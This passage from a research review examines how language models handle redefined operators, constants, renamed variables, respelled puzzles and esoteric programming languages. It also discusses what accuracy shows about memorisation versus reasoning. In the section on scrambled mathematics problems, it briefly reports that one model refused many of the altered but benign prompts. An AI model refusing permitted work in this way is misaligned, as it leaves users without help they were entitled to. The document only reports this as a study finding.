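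### When larger models do worse

Learned meanings may interfere more in larger models, because these usually learn more from their training data. When performance falls as models grow, researchers call it inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues held a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks that show this effect, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions.

One winning task, Redefine, has 1,244 questions. In one example, π is redefined as 462 and the model must choose 4 or 3 as its first digit. In every series of models tested, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest did worse than the smallest. In over half of the series, the largest scored at or below chance. People who answered a sample of the questions agreed with the intended answers every time.

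The prompt contains the number 462, so a small model that knows little about π and tends to repeat recent text would choose 4 even without applying the definition. A larger model also knows that π begins with 3. The results are therefore good evidence that learned knowledge interferes, but weak evidence that small models are better at applying definitions.

Most of the models had only been pre-trained, but later training to follow instructions doesn't always help. In another winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence without correcting the mistakes in it, and inverse scaling was stronger in two series that had received such training. In a few other series, accuracy recovered somewhat at the largest sizes.

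Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, found the same problem in program code. Python allows a programmer to exchange the names of two built-in functions in a single line:

```
len, print = print, len
```

Normally, len returns the length of something and print displays it. A single line of code can swap the two names, so that print returns the length and len displays. The researchers put a line of this kind before each of 1,000 functions from public code. They then compared the probability that a model gave to the original function, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected version with the two names exchanged.

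Every model preferred the wrong version every time. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, the preference was generally stronger in larger models. The trend was mostly flat for CodeGen, a family trained on code, and the larger of two Codex models did better than the smaller. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed chat models both versions and asked for the correct one, which random guessing would pick half the time. Two Claude models chose it 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4% of the time.

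The models may have seen some of these functions during training, so their preference could come partly from memorized text as well as from the learned meaning of print. The programs in PLSemanticsBench avoid much of this problem because the model has to work out values instead of choosing between an original function and an altered one.

### Redefined constants

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou et al., 2025) tested 19 models on redefined units of measure and 15 redefined constants, such as π and the speed of light. Some prompts gave a constant a new number that was close to the real one (π = 4.5), far from it (π = 500) or absurd (π = -10). Others gave it the value of another constant ("swapping"). The questions had three levels of difficulty. For π, the easiest asked for its first digit, the next asked for π times 3, and the hardest asked for the Earth's surface area.

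In the study, an anchored response is one that was correct before the redefinition but is wrong afterwards. The table gives the results for the hardest questions and the hardest swaps, in which the two constants differ greatly in size. The models answered without a list of options.

| Model | Correct with the usual value | Anchored after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 80% | 33% |
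| Llama 405B | 73% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 27% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67% | 47% |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 53% | 73% |

Anchoring rose with size in both families, but each percentage is based on only 15 questions, so Llama's increase from 20% to 53% is a difference of five answers. Larger models were not more anchored in general, since anchoring in the Llama family fell with size on medium-difficulty questions with the same swaps, from 27% to 13% and then 7%.

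Part of the increase on hard questions comes from ability, because a model can give the usual answer only if it can work it out. When anchoring is divided by the share of questions each model got right with the usual value, it is 38% for Llama 8B, 42% for Llama 70B and 73% for Llama 405B, so only the increase to the largest model remains clear. The 73% reported for Mistral Large doesn't fit the study's definition, since the model got only 53% of the questions right and at most that share of its answers could change from right to wrong.

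Some of the hardest questions also have debatable answer keys. Redefining π as another constant doesn't change the Earth's size, so a model that reports the usual surface area is arguably right. In a program, + has only the meaning the rules give it, so the correct answer isn't debatable in this way.

Swapping two constants generally produced more anchoring than assigning one a new number. Llama 405B gave anchored answers to 27% of the hardest questions when the prompt assigned an absurd number, half its rate after a swap. Stringli and colleagues suggest that mentioning a second constant also cues that constant's learned value. If so, exchanging + and - may be harder than giving + an invented meaning, but their experiment doesn't test this for operators.

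Newer Claude models didn't clearly do better than older ones. On the same questions and swaps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave anchored answers 60% of the time, the highest rate of the six Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 40%, the same as the older Claude v2 and Claude Haiku. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning lowered anchoring only slightly, and only in some cases.

In PLSemanticsBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, handled the swap best, so these results don't suggest a simple effect of size either. Training and reasoning ability can evidently outweigh any disadvantage from stronger learned associations.

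### Stating the rules as code

The strength of a learned meaning may depend on how the prompt presents the rule. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) used the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which words on the board set the rules. For example, "Wall is stop" makes walls block the way, and a player can change that rule by pushing the words around.

The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in which the rules conflict with expectations, such as one in which lava is safe. The prompts stated the rules either in plain language or as code. The score was the probability of the move the rules require minus the probability of the move the usual meaning suggests, so a positive score means the model favoured the required move.

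| Model | Plain language | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Pythia 12B | -0.11 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 1B | -0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | -0.16 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | -0.18 | 0.29 |

In all three families, the score fell with model size when the rules were in plain language and rose when they were in code. Code raised the score for the largest model in each family but lowered it for the smallest Pythia and Qwen models. The smallest Qwen model with plain-language rules had the best score in the table.

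Xu and colleagues think that code strips words of their usual associations. But using code can't be a general remedy, because the models in the Python test failed on a redefinition written in code, and many models failed on PLSemanticsBench's formal rules. The results probably differ because "lava" has its strongest associations in ordinary language, while + and print have theirs in code. Changing the notation should help most when the new notation is unlike the kind of text in which the model learned the symbol's usual meaning.

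The study also had models solve complete levels of the game. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro had to list the moves directly, it solved 62% of the levels with ordinary rules but only 13% of those with conflicting rules. When it wrote a program to find the moves, it solved 71% and 31%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell from 58% to 13% with direct answers and from 69% to 31% with programs.

People who had watched a tutorial solved 96% of the ordinary levels and 82% of the conflicting ones, so the conflicting levels are somewhat harder even for people. But both models lost much more accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, are the newest models in any of these studies, so the studies don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

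### Symbols that form a misleading sentence

Learned associations can also interfere when the individual symbols have no usual mathematical meaning. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits and signs of simple additions with words and gave the model a list of what each word stood for. In one prompt, 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct answer is 40896, but the ordinary meaning of the sentence suggests "Paris".

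The table shows how often four models gave the correct sum. Each score is based on five additions, which the researchers repeated ten times.

| What replaces the digits and signs | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Words that form a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
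| Words that request a longer answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Words that request a short answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

GPT-4o always attempted the addition and never answered the misleading sentence, but it got most of the sums wrong in the last condition. The sentence apparently disrupted either the translation into digits or the calculation itself. DeepSeek R1 did answer the sentence in 10% of cases in the last condition.

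These results need some caution. Each condition uses only five sentences, so one unusually difficult sentence could lower a score by 20 points. Some sentences also use punctuation marks as digits, which might confuse a model for other reasons. GPT-4o and R1 have identical scores in four of the five conditions, which is surprising for two such different models, so the table is worth checking against the released data.

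De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought may make things worse by repeating the misleading words. Their evidence is that only the two reasoning models, o1 and R1, ever answered the sentence. But o1 also had the highest accuracy of the four models, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning is harmful in general.

### What reduces the errors

When the user can choose the notation, the simplest remedy is to avoid familiar symbols. QwQ 32B, for example, did far better with new symbols than with swapped ones. This remedy doesn't help if an existing program uses + in an unusual way, unless software first replaces the symbol.

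Examples of the new rule can also help. In the off-by-one task, Gemma-2's accuracy rose from 33% with four examples to 86% with 16. Half of the models that Stringli and colleagues tested on the hardest questions and swaps anchored least when the prompt included examples. The benefit was usually modest, since the best and worst ways of prompting differed by an average of 16 percentage points. Asking for a chain of thought didn't reliably reduce anchoring, just as it didn't help ordinary models with swapped operators.

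The PLSemanticsBench prompt has an example only for addition, so a next step would be to add one for each of the other swapped operators and measure the change in accuracy. The results from Goworek and Dubossarsky also suggest keeping the usual meaning out of the text that follows a definition. This is another reason to describe ordinary arithmetic in words in the small-step rules, although the effect on accuracy is unknown.

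Extra training has produced larger gains. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 600 paired examples from their game. The examples in each pair had the same map but contradictory rules, so the model couldn't get both right by relying on what walls usually do. The model learned to write a simulation of the level, and a separate search program then found the moves.

After training on paired examples, the model solved 76% of the levels with conflicting rules, compared with 60% after ordinary training on the same task. On levels with ordinary rules, it improved less, from 89% to 93%. The larger gain on conflicting levels is consistent with the paired examples reducing reliance on learned meanings, but it amounts to only seven of 45 levels. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* reports that training Llama 3 similarly helped most on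 tasks where the learned expectation was misleading.

The model trained on Baba Is You also did well on new maps and on some new combinations of rules. All of these tests used the same game, so it isn't clear whether such training would help a model run a program in which + means subtraction.

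## Other ways to change the form of a test

Exchanging the meanings of operators is one way to test how much a model depends on familiar material. Researchers have also respelled the words in language puzzles, renamed the variables in programs, scrambled the text of mathematics problems and asked for programs in languages that few people use. They compare a model's scores on the usual and changed versions. A lower score on the changed version does not necessarily show that the model depends on familiar material, because the change may have made the test harder for any reader.

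### When two versions are interchangeable

Exam boards face the same problem when they write a second version of an exam for candidates who resit it. This alternative form needs new questions so that nobody benefits from remembering the old ones, but it can replace the first version only if it measures the same ability at the same difficulty.

Classical test theory, a statistical theory of mental tests, makes this requirement precise. It treats a score X as the sum of a true score T, the average a person would get over many repetitions of the test, and a random error E:

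$$X = T + E$$

Two forms are strictly parallel if every person has the same true score on both and the errors have the same variance. A large group should then get nearly the same average on each.

The swap condition adds the work of suppressing a habit, so it is not a strictly parallel form of the standard condition. People also find it hard to suppress a habit. In the Stroop task, a psychology experiment, they take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. They understand the instructions, but following them takes more effort.

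Changing the form of a test can lower a model's score because the model gets less help from what it learned in training, because that knowledge now interferes, or because the new version takes more work for other reasons. The table shows what each design in this section changes.

| What the testers change | What stays the same | What else may become harder |
|---|---|---|
| A rule, such as the number base | The general procedure | Suppressing the usual rule |
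| The words in a planning puzzle | The puzzle and its solution | Keeping track of odd terms |
| The spelling of a foreign language | The grammar and the steps to the solution | Reading unfamiliar strings |
| The names in a program | Every operation and result | Telling the names apart |
| A program's input | The program | Handling unusual values |
| The layout of a mathematics problem | The problem and its answer | Restoring the text |
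| The programming language of the answer | The problem and its tests | Building basic operations from scratch |

### Counterfactual tasks and disguised puzzles

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential set of such tests. It paired 11 ordinary tasks with counterfactual versions, in which one of the usual assumptions no longer holds. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the last digit is 0 and 1 carries over. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, which gives 100.

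Another task used a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, which is close to redefining a symbol. GPT-4 and three other models of the time often did better than chance on the counterfactual versions, but generally did worse than on the usual ones.

The researchers used comprehension checks, as Thimmaiah and colleagues later did. For arithmetic, they asked which number follows a given one in the new base. A model that answers correctly can identify when to carry, so its wrong sums probably don't result from a failure to understand base 9. But such a check takes one step and the task takes several, so passing it doesn't show that the two versions of the task are equally hard.

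Disguised planning puzzles keep every rule and change only the words. In Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in AI research, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld gives the same actions unrelated names, so picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". The prompt states what each action requires and changes. The new names don't affect a conventional planning program, because it uses only these rules.

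At first, disguising the puzzles sharply lowered language models' scores. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary puzzles and 0.8% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

o1-preview's score fell further, to 37.3%, when random strings replaced the misleading words. Interference from the usual meaning of "attack" therefore can't be the main reason it struggled. The more likely cause is losing the helpful words or having to keep track of strange ones. The version with misleading words had also been public for some time, so o1-preview may have seen it in training.

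Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that disguising the words in planning problems lowered the scores of all the language models they tested, but less severely than earlier studies had reported for older models. On ordinary problems, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planner.

### New spelling for linguistics puzzles

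The UK Linguistics Olympiad gives school students words or sentences in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and asks them to work out the grammar. A language model may already know the language, so *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) respells the foreign words in 82 of these problems so that models cannot recognise the language but can still find the patterns.

Random respelling would have made some problems impossible. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the last vowel of the word. The vowels form four pairs, one for each ending, and a solver can discover the rule only if the respelling keeps each pair together. Experts in linguistics olympiads therefore wrote separate respelling rules for every problem, and the researchers used these to make up to six new versions of each.

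The best models got about 59% of the original questions right. GPT-5 had the highest score on the respelled ones, 48%. The respelled words have no familiar meaning, so this design is closer to the new-symbol condition than to the swap condition. It mainly removes the help that models get from familiar words, and there is little reason to expect a conflict with learned meanings.

To see how much models had been relying on prior knowledge, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. In one case, it translated an English sentence into correct Welsh.

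Knowledge of the language seems to matter more than memory of published answers. The researchers tested some models on five olympiad problems that had not yet appeared online, and respelling lowered accuracy by a similar amount. In the two hardest groups of problems, the drop was also larger for languages with more speakers. Some of the largest drops were for Japanese and Finnish (59 percentage points each) and Italian (57 points).

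The researchers also measured how much harder the new spelling is for people by randomly giving 172 participants either an original or a respelled problem from a set of six fairly easy ones. Scores were 5.7 points lower with the new spelling. On the same six problems, the models lost an average of 8.6 points, but the reasoning models lost 5.8, about the same as people.

Extra reading effort could therefore account for the whole drop for reasoning models on easy problems. If new spelling lowered people's scores by 5.7 points on all 82 problems, the same effect would account for about half of the 11-point drop in the best models' scores. This is only a rough guide, because there is no human comparison for the hardest problems, where the link with the number of speakers was clearest.

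Unusual spelling could also split words into unhelpful tokens. The researchers tested this with Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, by making it process each character separately. Its accuracy on respelled problems fell from 5.0% to 3.5% instead of rising. But with scores this low, the test might have missed a benefit that a stronger model would get.

GPT-5 was also inconsistent across versions of the same problem. When Khouja and colleagues counted only the version of each question that it did worst on, its score fell from 48% to 29%. Some drop is expected, since the lowest of several scores can't be higher than their average, but a model that applied the same reasoning to every version would lose much less.

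### Renamed variables

Programs allow a cleaner change, because consistently renaming the variables and functions a programmer has defined doesn't affect what the program does. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues renamed everything in 37 Python classes from the benchmark ClassEval and 96 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. They then asked models to predict the programs' output.

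The new names were of four kinds: generic names, such as var1; strings of easily confused characters; terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine; and misleading names, such as compute_max for a function that adds numbers. The table shows average accuracy on the LiveCodeBench programs over five runs.

| Model | Original names | Generic | Easily confused | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
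| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Easily confused names lowered accuracy most for all four models, by 8 to 24 points. Misleading names lowered it by less than 6 points. If conflict with learned meanings were the main problem, the misleading names should have lowered accuracy most. Easily confused names probably made the programs harder to follow, as they would for a person, so they don't produce a parallel form.

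A misleading variable name also differs from a redefined operator. A reader can ignore the name of a function called `compute_max` and follow the code inside, but can't run the program without deciding what `+` means.

On the ClassEval programs, misleading names were the more harmful of the two for GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder. But the differences were about 4 points, and with only 37 programs, each program accounts for 2.7 points.

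Le and colleagues also checked for memorised answers. They gave the programs new inputs that produced new outputs, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. With the original names, GPT-4o did this 13 times on the LiveCodeBench programs. The count fell to 5 with easily confused names and 2 with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, it fell from 9 to 5 and 3.

These mistakes resemble prior-consistent errors, since the answers would have been right for the familiar version. They are strong evidence that some correct answers on published tests come from memory, and that familiar names help trigger recall. But the numbers are small, and DeepSeek V3 made no such mistakes on LiveCodeBench.

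### New inputs and rewritten code

Spiess and colleagues' results on CRUXEval may have a similar explanation. They made ten new inputs for each of 684 programs. In separate tests, they kept the original inputs and either renamed the variables or rewrote the code without changing what it does, for instance by turning a for loop into a while loop or adding lines that have no effect. The table gives the accuracy of three commercial models.

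| Model | Original | New inputs | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 96% | 98% |

Gemini 3 Pro's small losses show that the changed versions are not much harder in themselves. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points or more each time. It gave the right output for all ten new inputs on 56% of the programs, compared with 97% for Gemini.

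Changing the instructions had an equally large effect. In another test, Spiess and colleagues told the models to track data types and to report any error the program would cause. GPT-5.2 then scored 76% on both the original and the new inputs, so the gap closed, but only because the higher score fell.

GPT-5.2 scored 99% only when the instructions, the program and the input all matched the published benchmark. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, in which case GPT-5.2's accuracy when it has to work out new answers under these settings would be closer to 76% or 80%. The study doesn't test for memorisation directly, and the new instructions themselves caused some mistakes. In about 4% of the cases that GPT-5.2 had previously got right, it now predicted an error that didn't occur.

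Oddly, GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, did better than GPT-5.2 on every changed version. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano may be a compressed model and that compression made it more robust. A simpler possibility is that the two models reasoned for different lengths of time, since the researchers left all settings at their defaults. In Chen and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy halved at the lowest reasoning setting.

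### Scrambled mathematics problems

Other tests keep the task the same and change only how its text is arranged. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) does this in 13 ways to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Some versions reverse the order of the words, or of the letters within each word. Others write the text up and down the columns of a grid, or alternate the words of two different problems. The prompt explains how to restore the text, and the answer stays the same.

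One version, called Opposites, is close to the swap condition. It replaces words with their opposites and defines the replacements in the prompt. For example, "the least prime number" becomes "the most antiprime", with a note that "most" means "least". Another version puts "not not" in front of words, which leaves the meaning the same if the reader cancels the two negatives.

Golikov and colleagues describe two of the three frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as largely resilient. The third, Claude Opus 4.6, refused to answer many of the altered prompts. A refusal lowers the score but isn't evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

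The five open-weight models did much worse, with average accuracy drops of up to 54% across the 13 versions and up to 100% on some. A wrong answer could mean that the model failed to restore the text or that it failed to solve the problem. Restoring the text also uses tokens, and answers that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong.

To test the models without making them restore text, the researchers put several ordinary problems in a single prompt and scored only the last one. The open-weight models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate after solving other problems. The researchers think the earlier reasoning distracts the model from the current problem.

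In a test with redefined symbols, a model that checks the meaning of every operator writes a longer chain of thought, and the length alone could make it less accurate.

Golikov and colleagues consider their changes trivial for a person with pen and paper, and they used software to confirm that each one is reversible. But restoring a paragraph from a zigzag of letters takes a person far longer than reading the original, and the effort may be quite different for a model that processes text in tokens.

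### Writing programs in rare languages

The most drastic change is to replace the whole programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) tested models on 80 short programming problems in five esoteric languages, invented as jokes or experiments. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the five.

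The problems range from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, with 20 at each of four difficulty levels. A program counts as correct only if it passes six tests. The five models included GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They received documentation for the language but could not use other software. In some versions of the test, they could revise a program up to five times after seeing what it did.

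No model solved a problem above the easiest level in any rare language. GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving nine out of 20 easy problems in Befunge-98, a language in which the program is a grid of characters and execution can move in four directions. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised average accuracy by only 0.8 points.

An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* said that high scores on ordinary coding tests increasingly reflect "memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The revised version presents the benchmark as a test of performance on unfamiliar languages. This more modest description fits the evidence better, but it is still hard to separate the effect of the languages' unfamiliarity from that of their difficulty.

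Brainfuck shows the problem. It has eight commands and no variables, only a row of memory cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255. The command + adds 1 to the current cell, - subtracts 1, and > and < move to the next or previous cell. Square brackets repeat the commands between them until the current cell is 0. To add the second cell to the first, a programmer writes:

```
>[-<+>]<
```

The program moves right to the second cell, subtracts 1, moves left, adds 1 to the first cell and moves right again. It repeats these steps until the second cell reaches 0. This method works only for small numbers. The program also reads input as characters, so it receives the digit 5 as the number 53. To add 120 and 345, it has to convert each digit, carry where necessary and turn the result back into characters. A Python program can do the same addition with a few familiar words and a plus sign.

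All five languages are Turing-complete, so they can in principle express any computation that Python can, though not necessarily as easily. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are hard by design, even for a reader with the full documentation.

But they think scarce training data is the more important cause. They measure scarcity by the number of GitHub projects labeled with the language's name.

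| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Among the rare languages, scores don't follow this measure. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck, but the highest score. Shakespeare, whose programs look like play scripts, has the fewest projects but scored higher than Whitespace. The low scores differ by only a few problems, but they show no sign that more data means better results.

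Sharma and Chopra also report that GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 usually ran but often gave wrong results, while those in the other three languages mostly failed before running. They attribute the difference to scarcity and count Befunge-98 among the better-documented languages, although Whitespace has more projects. The design of the languages may explain it better. In Whitespace, for instance, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, which makes it unusually hard to write a valid program as ordinary text.

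They also argue that difficulty alone rarely makes a frontier model fail almost completely. AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found new algorithms, so they should be able to do short programming exercises. But skill at hard mathematics doesn't imply skill at tracking hundreds of memory cells.

Sharma and Chopra concede that their results don't isolate the cause. To do so, they suggest inventing small languages of equal complexity and varying how much of each a model sees in training. This would hold difficulty constant, unlike the comparison between Python and Brainfuck.

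### Agents that write Python instead

Three months later, the same lab found that agents with tools could solve nearly all of these problems. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents the same 80 problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions to each problem.

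| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 21% | 14% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

Without tools, GPT-5.4 had solved at most 6% of the Brainfuck problems and none of the Whitespace problems. Access to an interpreter is not enough to explain the change. EsoLang-Bench's project page reports earlier runs in which agents also had interpreters, and the best agent, OpenAI's Codex, solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems.

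The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. The instructions hadn't suggested this strategy, which is known as metaprogramming. On one easy Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-character output passed all six tests.

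A generator helps because Python can give each memory cell a name, so the agent no longer has to keep track of which cell holds which value. Python can also store a routine, such as one that prints a number, for use in later problems.

The researchers then prohibited generators. On Brainfuck, the number of problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. Both models also did much worse on Befunge-98. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust, so the choice of Python made little difference.

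These drops may overstate the importance of generators. To enforce the ban, the researchers also removed the agents' general command-line access, which has other uses, such as running a script that tries many inputs. Still, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems without a generator, about six times its best score in the original benchmark. Its original score therefore underestimated even how well it could write Brainfuck directly, at least when it had a workspace and more chances to revise.

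A description of the strategy alone did not help weaker agents much. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them a written description of what Opus had done, either by itself or with a small library of Python code for building generators. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with the description alone, the same as without it, and 64 when it also had the library. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5 without help, 8 with the description and 53 with both. Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. Sonnet had been given the right idea but couldn't carry it out without the library, much like a model that passes a comprehension check and then fails the task.

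The same lab ran both studies, so the second is not an independent check of the first. A different team, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), report similar behaviour in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, where coding agents sidestep unfamiliar languages by working out a solution in Python first.

An agent that writes a generator must still follow the rules of the rare language, because the generator's output has to run correctly under them, but it applies those rules by hand less often. An agent could handle redefined operators the same way, by writing an interpreter in which + subtracts. It would then have to get the new meaning right once, when writing the interpreter, instead of at every + in a long run.

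Having the agent write an interpreter might prevent many of the lapses that build up in a chain of thought, but the agent could still write a symbol's usual meaning into the interpreter. In Xu and colleagues' tests with Baba Is You, writing programs helped models on levels with conflicting rules, but they still failed to solve most of those levels.

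## What accuracy does and does not show about reasoning

High accuracy on ordinary programs is not enough to show that a model reasons from the rules in the prompt. Nor does a collapse in accuracy when symbols change meaning show, by itself, that the model had only memorised its earlier answers, though people draw both conclusions from such scores.

### How much a right answer proves

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which an answer should change someone's opinion. Take two hypotheses: the model applies the rules in the prompt (R), or it applies the meanings it learned in training (L). To get the odds after seeing an answer, multiply the odds beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the answer is under each hypothesis:

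$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{answer})}{P(L \mid \text{answer})} = \frac{P(R)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid R)}{P(\text{answer} \mid L)}$$

Suppose that each kind of model slips on 2% of programs and that, after the swap, one slip in twenty happens to produce the final state the other kind would reach. The table gives the likelihood ratios for a program whose final state differs under the old and new meanings.

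| Condition and answer | Probability if the model uses the supplied rules | Probability if it uses learned meanings | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, right | 98% | 98% | 1 |
| Standard, wrong | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Swap, right | 98% | 0.1% | 980 |
| Swap, prior-consistent error | 0.1% | 98% | 1/980 |
| Swap, any other wrong answer | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1 |

In the standard condition, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the model answers, so even getting all 162 Human-Written programs right doesn't make either hypothesis more likely. After the swap, a single right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the supplied rules by 980. The figure of 980 depends on the invented slip rates, but the ratio in the standard condition is 1 whenever both kinds of model slip equally often.

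A perfect score on programs with standard symbol meanings could even be evidence that a model is not using the supplied rules, because looking up dozens of written rules probably causes more errors than using familiar meanings. If a model gets 95% of programs right when it looks up the rules and 98% when it uses learned meanings, a score of 162 out of 162 is about 150 times as likely when it uses learned meanings.

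High standard accuracy is still good evidence that a model can do arithmetic and keep track of variables beyond a few lines. A model that lacked either ability would not get 98% of final states right on programs it had never seen.

### Memorised answers and learned conventions

The second conclusion, that failure after a redefinition exposes memorisation, appears in the introduction to the validity study. Marinov and colleagues write that if someone redefines the comparison operator, a model that knows a standard sorting algorithm often "simply guesses the standard sorted output". They see this as a gap between rote memorisation and genuine reasoning. But a model can't remember the sorted version of a list it has never seen. It has to sort the numbers, and it mistakenly puts them in the usual order.

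A pocket calculator makes the same kind of mistake. It can add 3045 and 1078 without having the sum stored, but its + key still adds if a note taped to the case redefines + as subtraction. The next table separates three things a model might have.

| What the model has | Familiar program | New program | New program with swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | right | wrong | wrong |
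| A procedure with fixed operator meanings | right | right | wrong |
| A procedure that takes operator meanings from the prompt | right | right | right |

A low score after the swap rules out the last row but doesn't distinguish between the first two. Scores on new programs do, and they suggest that some of the failing models are closer to the middle row. GPT-5-mini got more than half of the Fuzzer-Generated programs right in the standard condition, and it can't have remembered the results because the programs were random. It got far fewer right after the swap. Evidently it could carry out long computations, but mostly when the symbols had their usual meanings.

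Memorising a convention is not a defect in itself, since everyone who can do arithmetic has memorised that + means addition. The three rows are also simplified, because Santoro and colleagues consider symbol use a matter of degree, and a model may use the prompt's definition for one operator and the meaning it learned in training for another.

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, which introduced base-9 sums and similar tasks, draws a more careful conclusion than its title suggests. It predicts that accuracy will drop if models use procedures that fit only the usual conditions, and it concludes that their ability depends at least partly on such procedures. Using a procedure that works only in base 10 isn't reciting, because the procedure can still add numbers that the model has never seen together.

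A model can also reach the right answer by recognising what a program is for. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a Java program that computes a binomial coefficient, in this case the number of ways to choose two items from three. Based on the method's name, binomialCoefficient, the model used the textbook formula instead of following the code. The formula works for new inputs, so the model wasn't recalling an answer, but it would probably miss a mistake in the code.

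### The dispute over altered alphabets

Psychologists and computer scientists have argued since 2023 about a similar drop in accuracy on letter puzzles. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and must change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people turn i j k l into i j k m. That year, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that the model had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

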